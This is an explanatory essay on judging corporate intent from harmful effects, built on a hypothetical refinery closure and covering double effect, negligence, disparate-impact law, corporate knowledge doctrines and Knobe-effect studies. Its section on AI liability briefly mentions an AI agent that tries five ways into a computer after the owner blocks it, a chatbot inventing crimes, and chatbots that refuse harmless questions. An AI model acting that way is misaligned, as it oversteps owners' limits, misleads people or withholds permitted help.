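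By the same reasoning, the January closure was permissible if the danger from the pipes justified the shortage. The extra earnings can't help justify it, but a manager's hope for them doesn't make a necessary repair wrong. If the repair could safely have waited until May, when a closure would have hurt fewer people, closing in January was unjustified even if nobody at the company cared about the earnings.

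In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), Scanlon distinguishes an act's permissibility from its meaning, which is the significance that the agent's willingness to perform it has for other people. He argues that blame responds to meaning. In *Shoulds and Shouldn'ts*, Gibbard gives the example of a tyrant who spares an innocent man from torture solely for the good publicity. The tyrant did what morality demands, but his other prisoners have little reason to feel safer.

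According to Grover's review of *Moral Dimensions*, Scanlon thinks permissibility "rarely" depends on the agent's reasons, so he allows exceptions. In one of his examples, a man tells a close friend his plans to run for office, while she secretly intends to run for the same post. She should not let him go on, because he is confiding in her on a false assumption about her intentions. Markoč (2016) defends the stronger claim that an intention is never in itself a reason why an act is permitted or forbidden.

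Defenders of double effect deny that it has absurd results in cases like the doctor's. FitzPatrick (2003), in *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, argues that critics misunderstand the role of intention in the doctrine, and that the problem disappears if we distinguish types of act from particular instances. Giving a dying patient a lethal painkiller is a type of act, and this doctor giving it out of spite is an instance. If the doctrine applies to types, it could permit any doctor to give the drug, including the malicious one, as long as someone who aimed only to relieve the pain would be justified in giving it.

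This may make the doctrine defensible, but it does not help anyone who wants to condemn the fuel company for its motives. Under a doctrine about types, the question would be what could justify closing a refinery in these circumstances, not what these managers wanted.

### Negligence and strict liability

Many legal rules do not require intent. In a civil case, people are negligent if they take less care than a reasonable person would to prevent foreseeable harm. They may be liable even if the danger never occurred to them, and their failure need not be as gross as the *Model Penal Code* requires for criminal negligence.

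Strict liability is more demanding because a company that blasts rock with explosives must generally pay for the damage it causes, even if it took every reasonable precaution. A court therefore doesn't need to ask whether a careful company would have foreseen the accident.

Under a negligence standard, a regulator would ask whether the refinery's managers forecast the shortage, warned hospitals and looked for replacement fuel. Under strict liability, the company would simply pay for the harm the shortage caused. That would be easier to enforce, but a company that shut down because of a dangerous crack would pay as much as one that shut down for profit, and managers would have a reason to put off repairs. (Courts rarely award damages in negligence for purely financial losses, so a government that wanted to apply either standard to fuel prices would probably have to legislate.)

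### Griggs and disparate impact

Helen Feeney and the developer in *Arlington Heights* lost their constitutional claims because they could not prove a discriminatory purpose. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment, can be violated without one. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), Black employees challenged the company's requirement that workers have a high school education or pass a general intelligence test for certain jobs and transfers. The requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants, and neither had much to do with job performance.

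The lower courts found no discriminatory intent, so the appeals court allowed the requirements. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the employees. It held that Congress had directed the law at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation". Lawyers call this disparate-impact liability.

An unequal effect is not enough to win such a case. Under a 1991 statute, courts proceed in three steps:

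1. The worker must show that a particular practice causes the unequal effect.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective practice that would do less harm.

A regulator could adapt these steps to the refinery by asking whether the closure caused the shortage, whether the pipes needed the work, and whether the company had turned down an equally safe date that would have hurt fewer people.

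### Disparate impact in 2026

Refusing a harmless alternative can also be evidence that someone wanted the harm, and the Trump administration now wants to treat disparate impact only as evidence of intent. The Justice Department's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (Office of Legal Counsel, 2026) concluded in June that the federal guidelines on hiring tests are unconstitutional, objecting that they allow liability "without regard to an employer's likely intent". It reads the law as prohibiting a practice only if its effects and circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination, and employers can defend a practice by showing that it rationally serves a valid business purpose. It relies partly on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), where the Supreme Court read a section of the Voting Rights Act in a similar way.

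*Griggs* fits this reading poorly because the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. The lawyers reply that there was at least a serious risk of such intent, since Duke Power had rigidly segregated its jobs by race and introduced its new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. The timing is suspicious, and the company may well have wanted to keep Black workers out, but the justices did not rely on this. They held that a lack of discriminatory intent would not make the requirements lawful.

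The lawyers also argue that judging employers by effects encourages them to discriminate. New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters after white candidates did better than others, because it feared a disparate-impact claim. The Supreme Court held in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) that this was itself unlawful discrimination, since the city had no strong basis for expecting to lose such a claim.

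A rule based only on intent creates a different bad incentive, which is to avoid learning about side effects. According to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026), the DOJ's opinion complicates employers' decisions about whether to keep checking their hiring for unintentional bias. An employer that stops checking will foresee fewer of the unequal effects of its hiring, so a court will have less evidence that it knew about them.

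The opinion binds only the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII (Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*). It does not change the statute, and workers can still sue under federal or state law, but they can expect little help from federal agencies. The Education Department rescinded its disparate-impact rule in July (ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026), and the Federal Trade Commission has given up such cases (Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*).

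In October, the Supreme Court agreed to hear a case that raises the opposite problem, in which people allege a discriminatory purpose but may be unable to show an unequal effect. *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (Balingit, 2026) reports that a group of parents accuse a Maryland school district of designing its admissions policy for four selective schools to disadvantage Asian American children. A court dismissed the case because the schools had not admitted disproportionately few Asian American applicants. The justices will decide whether people who allege intentional discrimination through a race-neutral policy must also show that it harmed them disproportionately.

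### AI programs as risky agents

If the law requires proof of intent, a company might escape liability by giving a task to a computer program that has no intentions. Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that today's AI programs lack human-like intentions, and that responsibility should fall on the people and companies that design, train, host or use them. Where necessary, courts would presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Otherwise, courts would hold the people behind it to an objective standard, such as reasonable care, that is no lower than if they had used a person.

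Suppose a chatbot, asked what crimes a politician has committed, invents several. In the United States, a politician suing for defamation must show that whoever published the statement knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Ayres and Balkin think it makes no sense to ask this about a chatbot. They would treat it as a possibly defective product and ask whether its designers chose the training material carefully, filtered harmful answers, tested for false accusations and fixed problems as they appeared. The designers might also have to warn users, but a warning would not excuse careless design.

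Human intent would still matter. If the user wrote the prompt to get damaging material about the politician, true or not, and then published it, Ayres and Balkin would treat this as malice.

Their presumption resembles the one that Parliament abolished in 1967 and that *Sandstrom* barred from American criminal trials. They defend it by arguing that the law considers defendants' state of mind largely to protect human liberty. For example, people who could be sued for honest mistakes might be afraid to criticize politicians. A program, they argue, has no liberty to lose and does not censor itself out of fear. The argument is less convincing when applied to the companies, which do fear lawsuits and may respond by making their chatbots refuse harmless questions about public figures.

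Gervais and Nay take a rival view, proposing factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose. They point to experiments in which autonomous AI agents persisted in pursuing goals and developed their own strategies. Developers or users could still bear the responsibility. Suppose one AI agent breaks into an outside computer through a simple malfunction, while another tries five ways in after the owner blocks it. If both developers had been equally careful, a reasonable-care standard might treat the two cases alike, while an approach that examined the agents' own conduct could distinguish them.

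Holding people responsible also requires identifying them. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes Shruti Rajagopalan, who observes that corporations and other nonhuman legal persons have always acted through human officeholders who can legally be questioned, prosecuted or replaced. An AI agent, she adds, sometimes has no identifiable human behind it.

When a court can find an agent's developers, they may say that they could not have foreseen the harm because the agent caused it in such an unusual way. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues that American negligence law should reject this defence. Similarly, refinery managers who should have foreseen a shortage can't excuse themselves by saying nobody could have predicted which hospital would run out of fuel.

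### What is lost without intent

Suppose two companies each closed a refinery in January for repairs that could have waited until May. One was careless, and the other wanted higher prices. A regulator that looks only at conduct might fine them equally and order both to forecast the effect of future closures on prices. The order would help the careless company avoid another shortage, but the profiteering company could use its forecast to pick the most profitable month to close. A ban on January closures would probably work only on the careless company. A large enough charge for causing shortages might deter both, though it could also deter urgent repairs.

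Intent also affects whether a company's word can be trusted. Both companies announced that they were closing for safety repairs. If one was really trying to raise prices, its announcement was misleading even if every statement about the pipes was true. The regulator can't inspect every pipe, so it needs to know how far to believe that company's next report of an urgent fault.

Scanlon's example of the rival candidate suggests that intent may even affect whether the closure was permissible. The regulator might let companies choose their closure dates on the understanding that they will do so for engineering reasons. A company that uses this freedom to create shortages is like the woman in Scanlon's example who lets her friend go on confiding in her. The regulator could fine the company for the January closure without establishing why it happened, but it should probably ask about motive before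 letting the company choose the date again next year.

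## Whether an organization can know and intend

Asking why the fuel company closed its refinery assumes that a company can have reasons of its own. People disagree about whether "the company knew" and "the company wanted" describe anything beyond what its directors, engineers and traders knew and wanted. The dispute matters to anyone who asks what the company foresaw or intended, but much less to people who infer a purpose from behaviour or judge only conduct.

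### French's decision structures

The philosopher Peter French gave one of the best-known arguments that companies can intend things. According to Youngstown State University lecture notes, he thought we can hold someone accountable for an event only if they caused it by acting intentionally. So we can hold a company accountable, and not just its staff, only if the company itself acts intentionally.

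French thought that companies have intentions because each has an internal decision structure. This consists of a chart of who holds which position and who answers to whom, and a set of rules for recognizing which decisions are the company's. If three directors raise their hands at a board meeting to approve a paper on closing a refinery, and the paper has come up through the engineering and finance departments, we can describe the event as three people raising their hands or as the company deciding to close the refinery. If they raised their hands in a restaurant, only the first description would apply.

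On this account, the company's reasons may differ from the directors' reasons. One director might vote for the closure because a rival has bribed him, and another because she wants to go home. But if the paper they approved is about dangerous pipes, and company policy is to repair dangerous pipes, the company's reason is safety.

French's account explains how a company can stick to a plan after everyone who made it has left. But it also gives directors an easy way to hide a motive. If they wanted higher prices, they could approve a paper about pipe safety, and on a simple reading of French, the company would have acted for safety.

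Another philosopher, John Danley, attacked the idea of a decision structure. According to Youngstown State University notes on his objections, he argued that if the charter and official rules define what a company does, a company can never act illegally. If the structure instead reflects how people really make decisions, it no longer provides a standard for telling the company's acts from its employees' private ones. The second claim seems too strong, because habits can create standards. If managers have approved closures by telephone for years, their staff can treat a call from the operations director as the company's decision and ignore a call from the director's brother, whatever the rulebook requires.

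### Three directors and one price rise

Christian List and Philip Pettit start from a problem about combining opinions. Suppose the refinery's board has three members. Ana thinks the closure will last a month and that a month's closure will raise prices. Ben also expects it to last a month but thinks the market can absorb it. Carol thinks a month's closure would raise prices but expects the plant to reopen within a week. All three assume that neither a shorter closure nor anything else would affect prices.

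| | Will the closure last a month? | Would a month's closure raise prices? | Will prices rise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carol | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each of the two premises has majority support among the directors, but a majority also rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The majority views are therefore inconsistent, even though each director's own views are consistent. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

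Changing the voting rule does not solve the problem. List and Pettit's 2002 theorem, which they discuss in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2004), shows that no method of combining judgments can generally give consistent results while meeting a few modest conditions. Roughly, the conditions are that the method works whatever consistent opinions the members hold, counts every member equally, and treats every question in the same way.

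A board therefore has to give something up, usually the practice of treating every question in the same way. This board expects prices to rise if it votes on the premises and accepts whatever follows from them, but not if it votes only on the conclusion.

So whether the company foresaw the price rise depends on how its board forms a view. If the directors normally settle the engineering question and the market question separately and then act on the results, the company was committed to expecting a rise, even though two of its three directors did not expect one. But most boards vote only on what to do. If this board voted only on whether to close the refinery, there may be no fact about what it expected.

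The company's behaviour might still show whether the company foresaw the rise. If the finance department budgeted for higher earnings that winter, someone with authority was acting on the forecast on the company's behalf. If nobody's work depended on the forecast, it would be more accurate to report that one director foresaw the rise and two did not. In either case the rise was foreseeable, because the board had all the information it needed to predict it.

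With only two premises, at least one director will always foresee the effect, because any two majorities of the same board share a member. With three premises, there may be no such director. Suppose prices will rise only if imports also fail to arrive in time. Ana expects the imports to arrive in time, while Ben and Carol do not. Each premise still has two votes out of three, but no director believes all three, so if the company foresaw this price rise, it did so even though no director did.

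List and Pettit take such gaps as a reason to treat some groups as agents in their own right. To stay consistent, a group must sometimes adopt a view that most of its members reject, so its view is not just a summary of theirs. Not every group qualifies. *Collective Wisdom* contrasts organized groups with a random crowd of pedestrians, which has no voting procedure or other mechanism for forming a joint judgment.

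### Is "the company wanted it" just shorthand?

A sceptic will answer that only the members have minds. Of the three people in the boardroom, only Ana pictured the higher prices. Even a verdict based on the premises comes from those three people's opinions and a rule that people chose. Danley added that anyone who credits a company with intentions has changed the meaning of "intend". In the new sense, he thought, we might have to say that plants and chess computers have intentions too.

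The best reply is that if "the company foresaw it" is shorthand, it should be possible to write it out in full. "Most directors foresaw it" is false of Ana's board, and "some director foresaw it" is true but would also be true of a board of fifty that had ignored one worried member. In the version with three premises, no statement about a director's foresight is enough. A full translation has to mention the procedure that turns the members' opinions into a decision, so it describes the organization as well as the people in it.

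The sceptic seems right about foresight in its everyday sense, which involves expecting something and being surprised if it doesn't happen. The reply to the sceptic is more convincing about intention, because different departments can share the planning and adjusting that Bratman treated as marks of intention. The traders might identify the best month for a shortage, the finance director might turn down replacement fuel, and a purchasing manager might buy up imports, all under a policy that outlasts any of them. But in practice, somebody in such a company would almost certainly have noticed what the policy was for.

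Danley's example of a chess computer is a good reason to be cautious about functional intent, the idea that a system intends whatever its decisions steer toward. But an observer can avoid the term's ambiguity by naming the people who wanted the effect or the procedure that favoured it.

### What courts count as the company's mind

Judges have to decide whether a company is guilty even if philosophers disagree about whether it has a mind. Suppose a law makes it a crime to knowingly raise fuel prices. Suppose also that Ana's certainty that prices would rise met the usual standard for knowledge, and that prices did rise.

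Under the traditional English rule, from *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd v Nattrass* (1971), a prosecutor who wanted to prove that a company had a guilty state of mind had to show that someone who represented its "directing mind and will" was behind the offence. Few people qualified. Slaughter and May's *Adding to the patchwork rather than wholesale revolution* cites a 2018 case against Barclays in which even the chief executive and the chief financial officer were not the bank's directing mind in the circumstances. The rule was also harder on small companies. The UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Bill* (2025) explains that a small firm may have one or two directors who oversee everything, while large companies share out responsibility so widely that prosecutors struggled to find anyone who met the test. Under this rule, Ana's knowledge would probably count as the company's only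 if the board had left the decision about the refinery to her.

American federal law starts from a broader rule, under which a company is liable for a crime that any employee commits within the scope of their job and at least partly for the company's benefit. *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* points out that a company could escape liability under this rule if its managers divided up the work so that no employee ever knew enough to be guilty.

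The best-known attempt to combine employees' separate knowledge into an organization's knowledge is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987). On 31 occasions, a customer, James McDonough, handed a teller several cheques, each for less than $10,000, and left with more than $10,000 in cash. The bank had to report withdrawals of that size and did not. The trial judge told the jurors that the bank's knowledge was "the totality of what all of the employees know" in the course of their work, so if three employees each knew one part of the reporting requirement, the bank knew all of it. The jurors convicted the bank but acquitted McDonough and two head tellers.

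On appeal, the bank objected that this instruction let jurors convict it of having poor internal communications. The judges replied that large companies divide knowledge among their employees, so jurors had to be able to combine what different employees knew. But the trial judge had not told jurors to combine employees' intentions the same way. To find that the bank broke the law willfully, jurors had to find either that an employee willfully failed to file a report or that the bank showed "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties.

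Later courts have been wary of pooling employees' knowledge. The D.C. Circuit (2010) considered a consulting firm, SAIC, that had assured the nuclear regulator that it had no conflicts of interest. The trial judge had told jurors to combine what all its employees knew. The appeals judges held that this was wrong under the False Claims Act, a civil law against defrauding the government, because it allowed someone to prove guilty knowledge from "scraps of 'innocent' knowledge" held by people who had never spoken to each other. They noted that the intent in *Bank of New England* had depended on particular employees. But they left room for a court to find a contractor deliberately ignorant or reckless if its structure kept it from learning that its claims were false.

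Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026) conclude in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* that courts have generally refused to combine innocent pieces of knowledge into guilty intent. In a case against Pacific Gas and Electric, a judge let an indictment stand although the prosecutor had told the grand jury to consider the actions of all the company's employees. But the judge later told the trial jurors that the company had acted willfully only if an individual employee had. In December 2025, senior Justice Department officials said that prosecutors should generally pursue a company only when they can also charge an individual.

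The case of Ana's board is easy under the ordinary American rule, which requires only one guilty employee. If she voted for the closure, certain that prices would rise, the company is probably guilty through her. Collective knowledge matters if she voted against it, because then the decision was made by two others who didn't know what she knew. It matters even more in the version with three premises, where nobody foresaw the rise.

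Section 12.3 of Australia's federal criminal code attributes intention, knowledge or recklessness to a company that authorized or permitted an offence, even tacitly. Prosecutors can prove the authorization or permission by showing that the board or a senior manager was involved. They can also look beyond individuals and show that the company's culture encouraged or tolerated breaking the law, or that the company failed to maintain a culture of obeying it. "Culture" here covers practices as well as written policies, so a company can be liable even if its written policies forbid the offence.

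But the official guide, the Attorney-General's Department's *Fault elements other than negligence*, argues that some individual must still have had the guilty state of mind. In its example, a crane driver at a firm with a poor safety culture kills a fellow worker. The same culture could lie behind either murder or manslaughter, so a court has to ask what the driver intended. The guide also reports the opposite reading by Eric Colvin, a law professor, who thinks the guilty state of mind can lie in a company's culture even when no individual has it. The guide's objection also applies to the refinery, because a culture of ignoring customers is consistent with wanting higher prices, knowing about them or never having thought about them.

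Britain's Law Commission declined to copy the Australian model. Peters & Peters' *Hauling companies into the dock* reports criticism in Australia that "corporate culture" was unclear and that the provisions had not led to successful prosecutions.

Parliament has widened the set of people whose crimes count as their company's. Under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, a company commits certain economic crimes if a senior manager commits them while acting within actual or apparent authority. A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant part in running, or making decisions about, the whole or a substantial part of the organization's activities. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 extended this rule to every criminal offence from 29 June 2026. According to Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the manager need not have meant to benefit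 the company, and the company cannot defend itself by showing that it had good procedures. When the law firm wrote in May 2026, prosecutors had brought no cases under the 2023 test.

The table applies each rule to the imaginary crime.

| Rule | Ana foresaw the rise and voted for the closure | Ana foresaw it but lost the vote | Nobody put the three premises together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directing mind | Guilty only if Ana counts as the directing mind | Not guilty | Not guilty |
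| Ordinary American rule | Probably guilty | Probably not guilty | Not guilty |
| Collective knowledge | Guilty | The company knew, but later courts might not convict | The company arguably knew, but later courts would probably not convict |
| Australia's code | Probably guilty, unless the company took proper care to prevent the offence | Not guilty on the official guide's reading, perhaps guilty on Colvin's | Not guilty on the official guide's reading, perhaps guilty on Colvin's |
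| UK senior manager | Guilty if Ana is a senior manager | Not guilty | Not guilty |

Most of these rules look for one person who both had the guilty state of mind and took part in the act. That protects companies from punishment for bad communication, but it also rewards them for keeping engineers and traders apart. In *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, Diamantis criticizes corporate law for applying the same doctrine of knowledge to companies of every size and industry. A multinational has to make an effort to pool what its employees know, while a three-person firm can hardly avoid doing so.

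None of the answers in the table shows that the company was trying to raise prices. If the crime required that purpose, Ana's certainty would at most be evidence of it, and a prosecutor would normally still have to find somebody who wanted prices to rise.

### Factions and mixed motives

Finding that person may not settle what the company wanted. Suppose a larger board of nine approves the January closure by six votes to three. Three of the six want safe pipes, and the other three want higher prices. The motion needed five votes, so it would have failed if either group had withheld its votes.

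Some directors voted to close the refinery to raise prices, and it would have stayed open without them. But two-thirds of the board did not vote for that purpose, and the closure depended just as much on the directors who were worried about the pipes. "The company wanted higher prices" could mean several things, some of them false. If five directors had voted for safety and only one for higher prices, the company would have closed the refinery even without that one director's vote, though he would still have intended the price rise.

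In discrimination cases, American courts ask whether a bad purpose was "a motivating factor". That test works fairly well for the even split. It is less clear how it applies to the lone profiteer, who had the motive but made no difference to the result.

Factions may also control different parts of a decision. The engineers might decide that the refinery must close, the trading director might choose January, and the finance director might keep the plant shut for an extra month. A regulator who finds that the company closed the refinery for safety, but chose the date and delayed reopening for profit, learns much more than one who reaches a single verdict on the whole closure. The regulator can also see which decisions to take out of the company's hands.

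Even one director can have two purposes. The finance director may have wanted both safer pipes and higher earnings, and may not know whether he would have voted for the closure if he hadn't expected it to raise earnings. If so, he couldn't give an interviewer a clear answer, even if he were honest.

### Records that could settle a case

Minutes and board papers are most useful for showing what the company knew. If the directors received the engineers' estimate of a month and the traders' price forecast together, it is hard to believe that nobody connected them. If only the traders saw the forecast, Ben's and Carol's ignorance is more plausible. Minutes are weaker evidence of motive, because whoever writes them knows that a regulator may read them, and a director who wants a shortage will usually discuss the pipes rather than admit that.

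Rejected options are better evidence of motive because they can separate purposes that the final decision served equally well. Suppose the papers included the option of a May closure, which was just as safe and no more expensive but would have raised prices much less. The directors who cared about the pipes had no reason to prefer January. If the emails show that they were happy with May and that the other three insisted on January, then the wish for higher prices explains the date, though it does not fully explain the closure.

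Incentive schemes are easy to misread. A bonus based on the whole group's earnings gives every manager a reason to welcome higher prices, but honest companies pay such bonuses too. A scheme that paid the refinery's planners for extra profits at other plants during a closure would be far more suspicious, especially if it was new that autumn. An investigator would still need to check whether the planners changed the closure dates in response.

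Investigators should also find out who had the authority to decide. An email from a trader who hopes for a shortage reveals little about the company's intent if nobody consulted him, but a great deal if he chose the date of its action.

The prosecutors in *Bank of New England* used several of these sources. A memo to branch managers and head tellers, the branch's manual and an auditor's conversations with the head tellers helped to show that the bank knew such withdrawals were reportable. An internal memo written after an investigation concluded that whoever managed the branch "would have to have known that something strange was going on". Law enforcement officers told the bank in August 1984 that McDonough's withdrawals were reportable, but it filed no reports on him until May 1985, after a grand jury subpoena. The most direct evidence of intent was a former teller's testimony that one head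 teller had deliberately not reported a withdrawal because McDonough was "a good customer".

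## How reliably people read intent from harmful effects

Most people who accuse a company of wanting to cause harm have never seen its emails or board papers. They judge from what happened, roughly what the company said about it, and their own anger. Psychologists have tested what people conclude from such limited evidence, and historians can sometimes use archives to check what governments concluded about each other's intentions.

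### The chairman who did not care

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003), the philosopher Joshua Knobe gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two short stories. In both, a vice-president tells the chairman of the board that a new programme will increase profits. The programme will also harm the environment in one version and help it in the other. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming (or helping) the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, which has the predicted effect.

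Most people who read about the harm (82%) said the chairman had intentionally harmed the environment, but only 23% of those who read about the benefit said he had intentionally helped it. Yet his goal was the same in both stories, and the effect on the environment was neither his goal nor a means to it.

Knobe then tested whether this was limited to companies. He told 42 people about a lieutenant who sends a squad to the top of a hill and cares only about capturing the hill. In one version, the lieutenant knows the move will put the soldiers in the enemy's line of fire, and 77% said he put them there intentionally. In the other, he knows it will take them out of the line of fire, and only 30% said he did so intentionally. Across both experiments, people rated the blame that harmful agents deserved at an average of 4.8 out of 6, and the praise that helpful agents deserved at only 1.4.

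This asymmetry is known as the Knobe effect. In *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026) put the chairman's story to a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany and found a wider gap than Knobe did. In their sample, 90.5% called the harm intentional and 7.5% called the benefit intentional. After adjusting for other characteristics, the gap was about 11 points wider among managers and about 20 points narrower among first-generation immigrants. The researchers did not correct for the many such comparisons they made, so they treat these differences as hypotheses for others to test.

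FORRT's replication atlas entry, *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, lists two more successful replications, one with a larger effect than the original. But an Iranian study, *سنجش تکرار پذیری اثر نوب* (roughly, "Measuring the Replicability of the Knobe Effect"), gave sixteen scenarios to 416 university students and did not find the asymmetry in any of them. Only 26 students read each scenario, but a gap as large as the German one would still have been hard to miss. The effect is robust in the countries where researchers have mostly looked for it, but it may not be universal.

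### Boards, companies and robots

People judge an organization's intent much as they judge the chairman's. In *The Group Knobe Effect*, Michael and Szigeti (2018) replaced him with a board, and then with a fictitious corporation, ACME Inc., whose data predicted the side effect. Participants rated their agreement that the group had acted intentionally on a scale from 0 to 8, and the researchers counted ratings of 5 or more as agreement.

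| Study | Agent | People | Called the harm intentional | Called the benefit intentional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knobe | Chairman | 78 | 82% | 23% |
| Knobe | Lieutenant | 42 | 77% | 30% |
| Schmidt-Petri and colleagues | Chairman | 2,295 | 90.5% | 7.5% |
| Michael and Szigeti | Board | 65 | 96.8% | 20.6% |
| Michael and Szigeti | Board whose members all opposed the plan | 102 | 75.9% | 22.9% |
| Michael and Szigeti | Company | 206 | 87.2% | 43.8% |

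In the fifth row, every director had personally opposed the programme and tried to stop it, but the interests of the company and its shareholders prevailed. Three-quarters of participants still said the board had harmed the environment intentionally.

Michael and Szigeti take this as evidence that ordinary people think of a board as an agent in its own right. Another of their experiments makes me less sure. They told 411 people about three named directors who had to follow a procedure that gave their personal views no influence over the decision. Averaged over the harm and help versions, participants rated the directors' own conduct at 5.1 out of 8 for intentionality if they had opposed the programme and tried to stop it, and 6.0 if they had supported it. Some participants may not have separated the directors from the board.

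Studies of machines give less consistent results. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, told 513 people about Jarvis, who grows potatoes with a fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot "who can take his own decisions". In some versions Jarvis knew about the pollution, and in some a dry season made it severe enough to make people ill. People attributed about as much knowledge and desire to the robot as to the company and the employee. Those who read that Jarvis knew about the pollution were more inclined to say he wanted it, but on average they still leaned towards saying he didn't.

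Participants did blame the robot less than the others when people fell ill. They even blamed a robot that knowingly caused illness less than one that knowingly polluted but, through luck with the rain, made nobody ill. Stuart and Kneer favour the explanation that when an AI does real damage, people start looking for a human who is responsible.

*You Did That on Purpose!* (Kegel and Ghanem, 2024) found a Knobe effect for a human and a lifelike android, but not for a less human-looking robot. In *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* (2025), people held a robot more responsible for bad outcomes than for good ones, but only if the story described it as having a mind. Bad outcomes did not make people see the robot's action as more intentional. So the Knobe effect may extend to some AI systems, but how the system looks and how the story describes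 it seem to matter a lot.

### Blame as a distortion, or as part of the concept

Psychologists and philosophers disagree about why people call the chairman's harm intentional. Some think people are mistaken because their anger at him distorts their view of what he was trying to do. *The Dual Process model* describes the judgment as intuitive but not logical, since the chairman never intended the side effect. The evidence that emotion is responsible is mixed. *Two Distinct Moral Mechanisms for Ascribing and Denying Intentionality* used behavioural and neural data to argue that emotion leads people to call harms intentional, while a different process, based on what is statistically normal, leads them to deny that benefits are intentional. *Cold Side-Effect Effect* concluded that emotion does not explain the asymmetry.

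Others think people are using the word "intentionally" correctly. Knobe's *Intentional action in folk psychology* (2003), which reports four experiments, concludes that judgements of good and bad are part of the ordinary concept of intentional action. This is close to Duff's view that "intentionally" is partly a moral judgement. If this is right, part of what the people in the park meant was that the chairman must answer for the harm, and they had not misread his mind.

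A third explanation is that people say "intentionally" only because "not intentionally" would sound like an excuse. Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler, in *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?*, tested this by letting people condemn the chairman without calling the harm intentional. They asked 67 people to rank four statements about him. The statement that he had harmed the environment knowingly and intentionally, and deserved blame, was the first choice of 52%. Another 21% preferred the statement that blamed him for knowingly harming it but denied that he had done so intentionally. Most people therefore seem to mean it when they say "intentionally".

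People who agree that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally may not think that is the best description. *Can Unintended Side Effects be Intentional?* (Guglielmo and Malle, 2010) found that people who could choose among several descriptions of his act usually said he harmed the environment knowingly, and rarely that he did so intentionally. These results are compatible because someone can agree with one description and still prefer another. A pollster who offers only "intentionally" and "not intentionally" will therefore get many more "intentionally" answers than one who also offers "knowingly".

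People can tell a means from a side effect. In a large replication project, Klein et al. asked almost 8,000 people about a bystander who diverts a runaway trolley, saving several people but killing one man. The act was judged permissible by 64% of people when the man's death was a side effect, compared with 53% when his body stopped the trolley.

The asymmetry extends beyond one adverb. *Moral judgment as information processing*, a review of the research, reports that people are also more likely to say that the harmful chairman *intended* the outcome, *decided* to bring it about, was *in favour* of it and even *knew* about it. This affects both steps of the argument from a foreseeable effect to an intended one. People who dislike a price rise caused by a refinery closure may be too quick to conclude both that the managers foresaw it and that they wanted it.

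### What this means for judging organizations

If blame distorts judgements of intent, observers should trust themselves least when the harm is worst. One check is to imagine a benefit that was just as predictable. Suppose that closing the refinery also made the air cleaner in the nearest town. Few people would conclude that the company closed it for the sake of the town's lungs. If they conclude from the same kind of evidence that it wanted higher prices, the harm is doing the work that evidence should do. (They may have better evidence for the second conclusion, such as the extra earnings, but then they should be able to point to it.)

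If the ordinary concept is partly moral, observers who say that the company "intentionally" raised prices are not mistaken, but they would be if they went on to predict that it will try to raise prices again. Nothing in Knobe's story suggests that the chairman would turn down a free filter that removed the pollution. On either reading, a poll in which 90% of the public says that a company harmed people intentionally is very weak evidence of what its managers were trying to do.

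One defence of the asymmetry is that we can learn more about a person from a decision's harmful side effects than from its beneficial ones. Almost anyone would go ahead with a profitable programme that also did some good, but a chairman who goes ahead despite a harm shows that he will accept it. That is useful to know, but it doesn't show that he is trying to cause the harm.

Reputation also affects these judgments. *Inferences about character and motive influence intentionality attributions about side effects* found that when a description made the agent sound like a good person, the asymmetry reversed, and people judged good side effects more intentional than bad ones. This is partly reasonable, because a company's record is a fair basis for an initial estimate of its intent. But it also means the public might blame one company and thank another for doing the same thing with the same foresight.

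Asking a chatbot for a neutral opinion may not help. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) tested several language models on 80 moral scenarios. The models showed no strong Knobe effect before fine-tuning, the further training that turns a model into an assistant. Fine-tuning increased the effect in every model tested.

### Seeing plans in accidents

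People may also see intent where, unlike in the chairman's case, nobody foresaw the effect. Rosset (2008), in *It's no accident*, proposed that adults judge every action to be deliberate by default and have to make an effort to see it as an accident. She showed people sentences such as "He set the house on fire", which could describe a deliberate act or an accident. Those who had to answer quickly judged more of the actions to be deliberate. In another of her studies, people remembered more of the accidental actions if they had judged intent than if they had judged pleasantness, perhaps because they had thought harder about them.

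The finding about speed has not held up well. In *Intentional inferences are not more likely than unintentional ones* (2012), time pressure did not make people more likely to see ambiguous actions as deliberate, and people responded faster and more consistently to unintentional actions. Relying heavily on the idea of a general human bias toward seeing intention would be unwise until more researchers have tested it.

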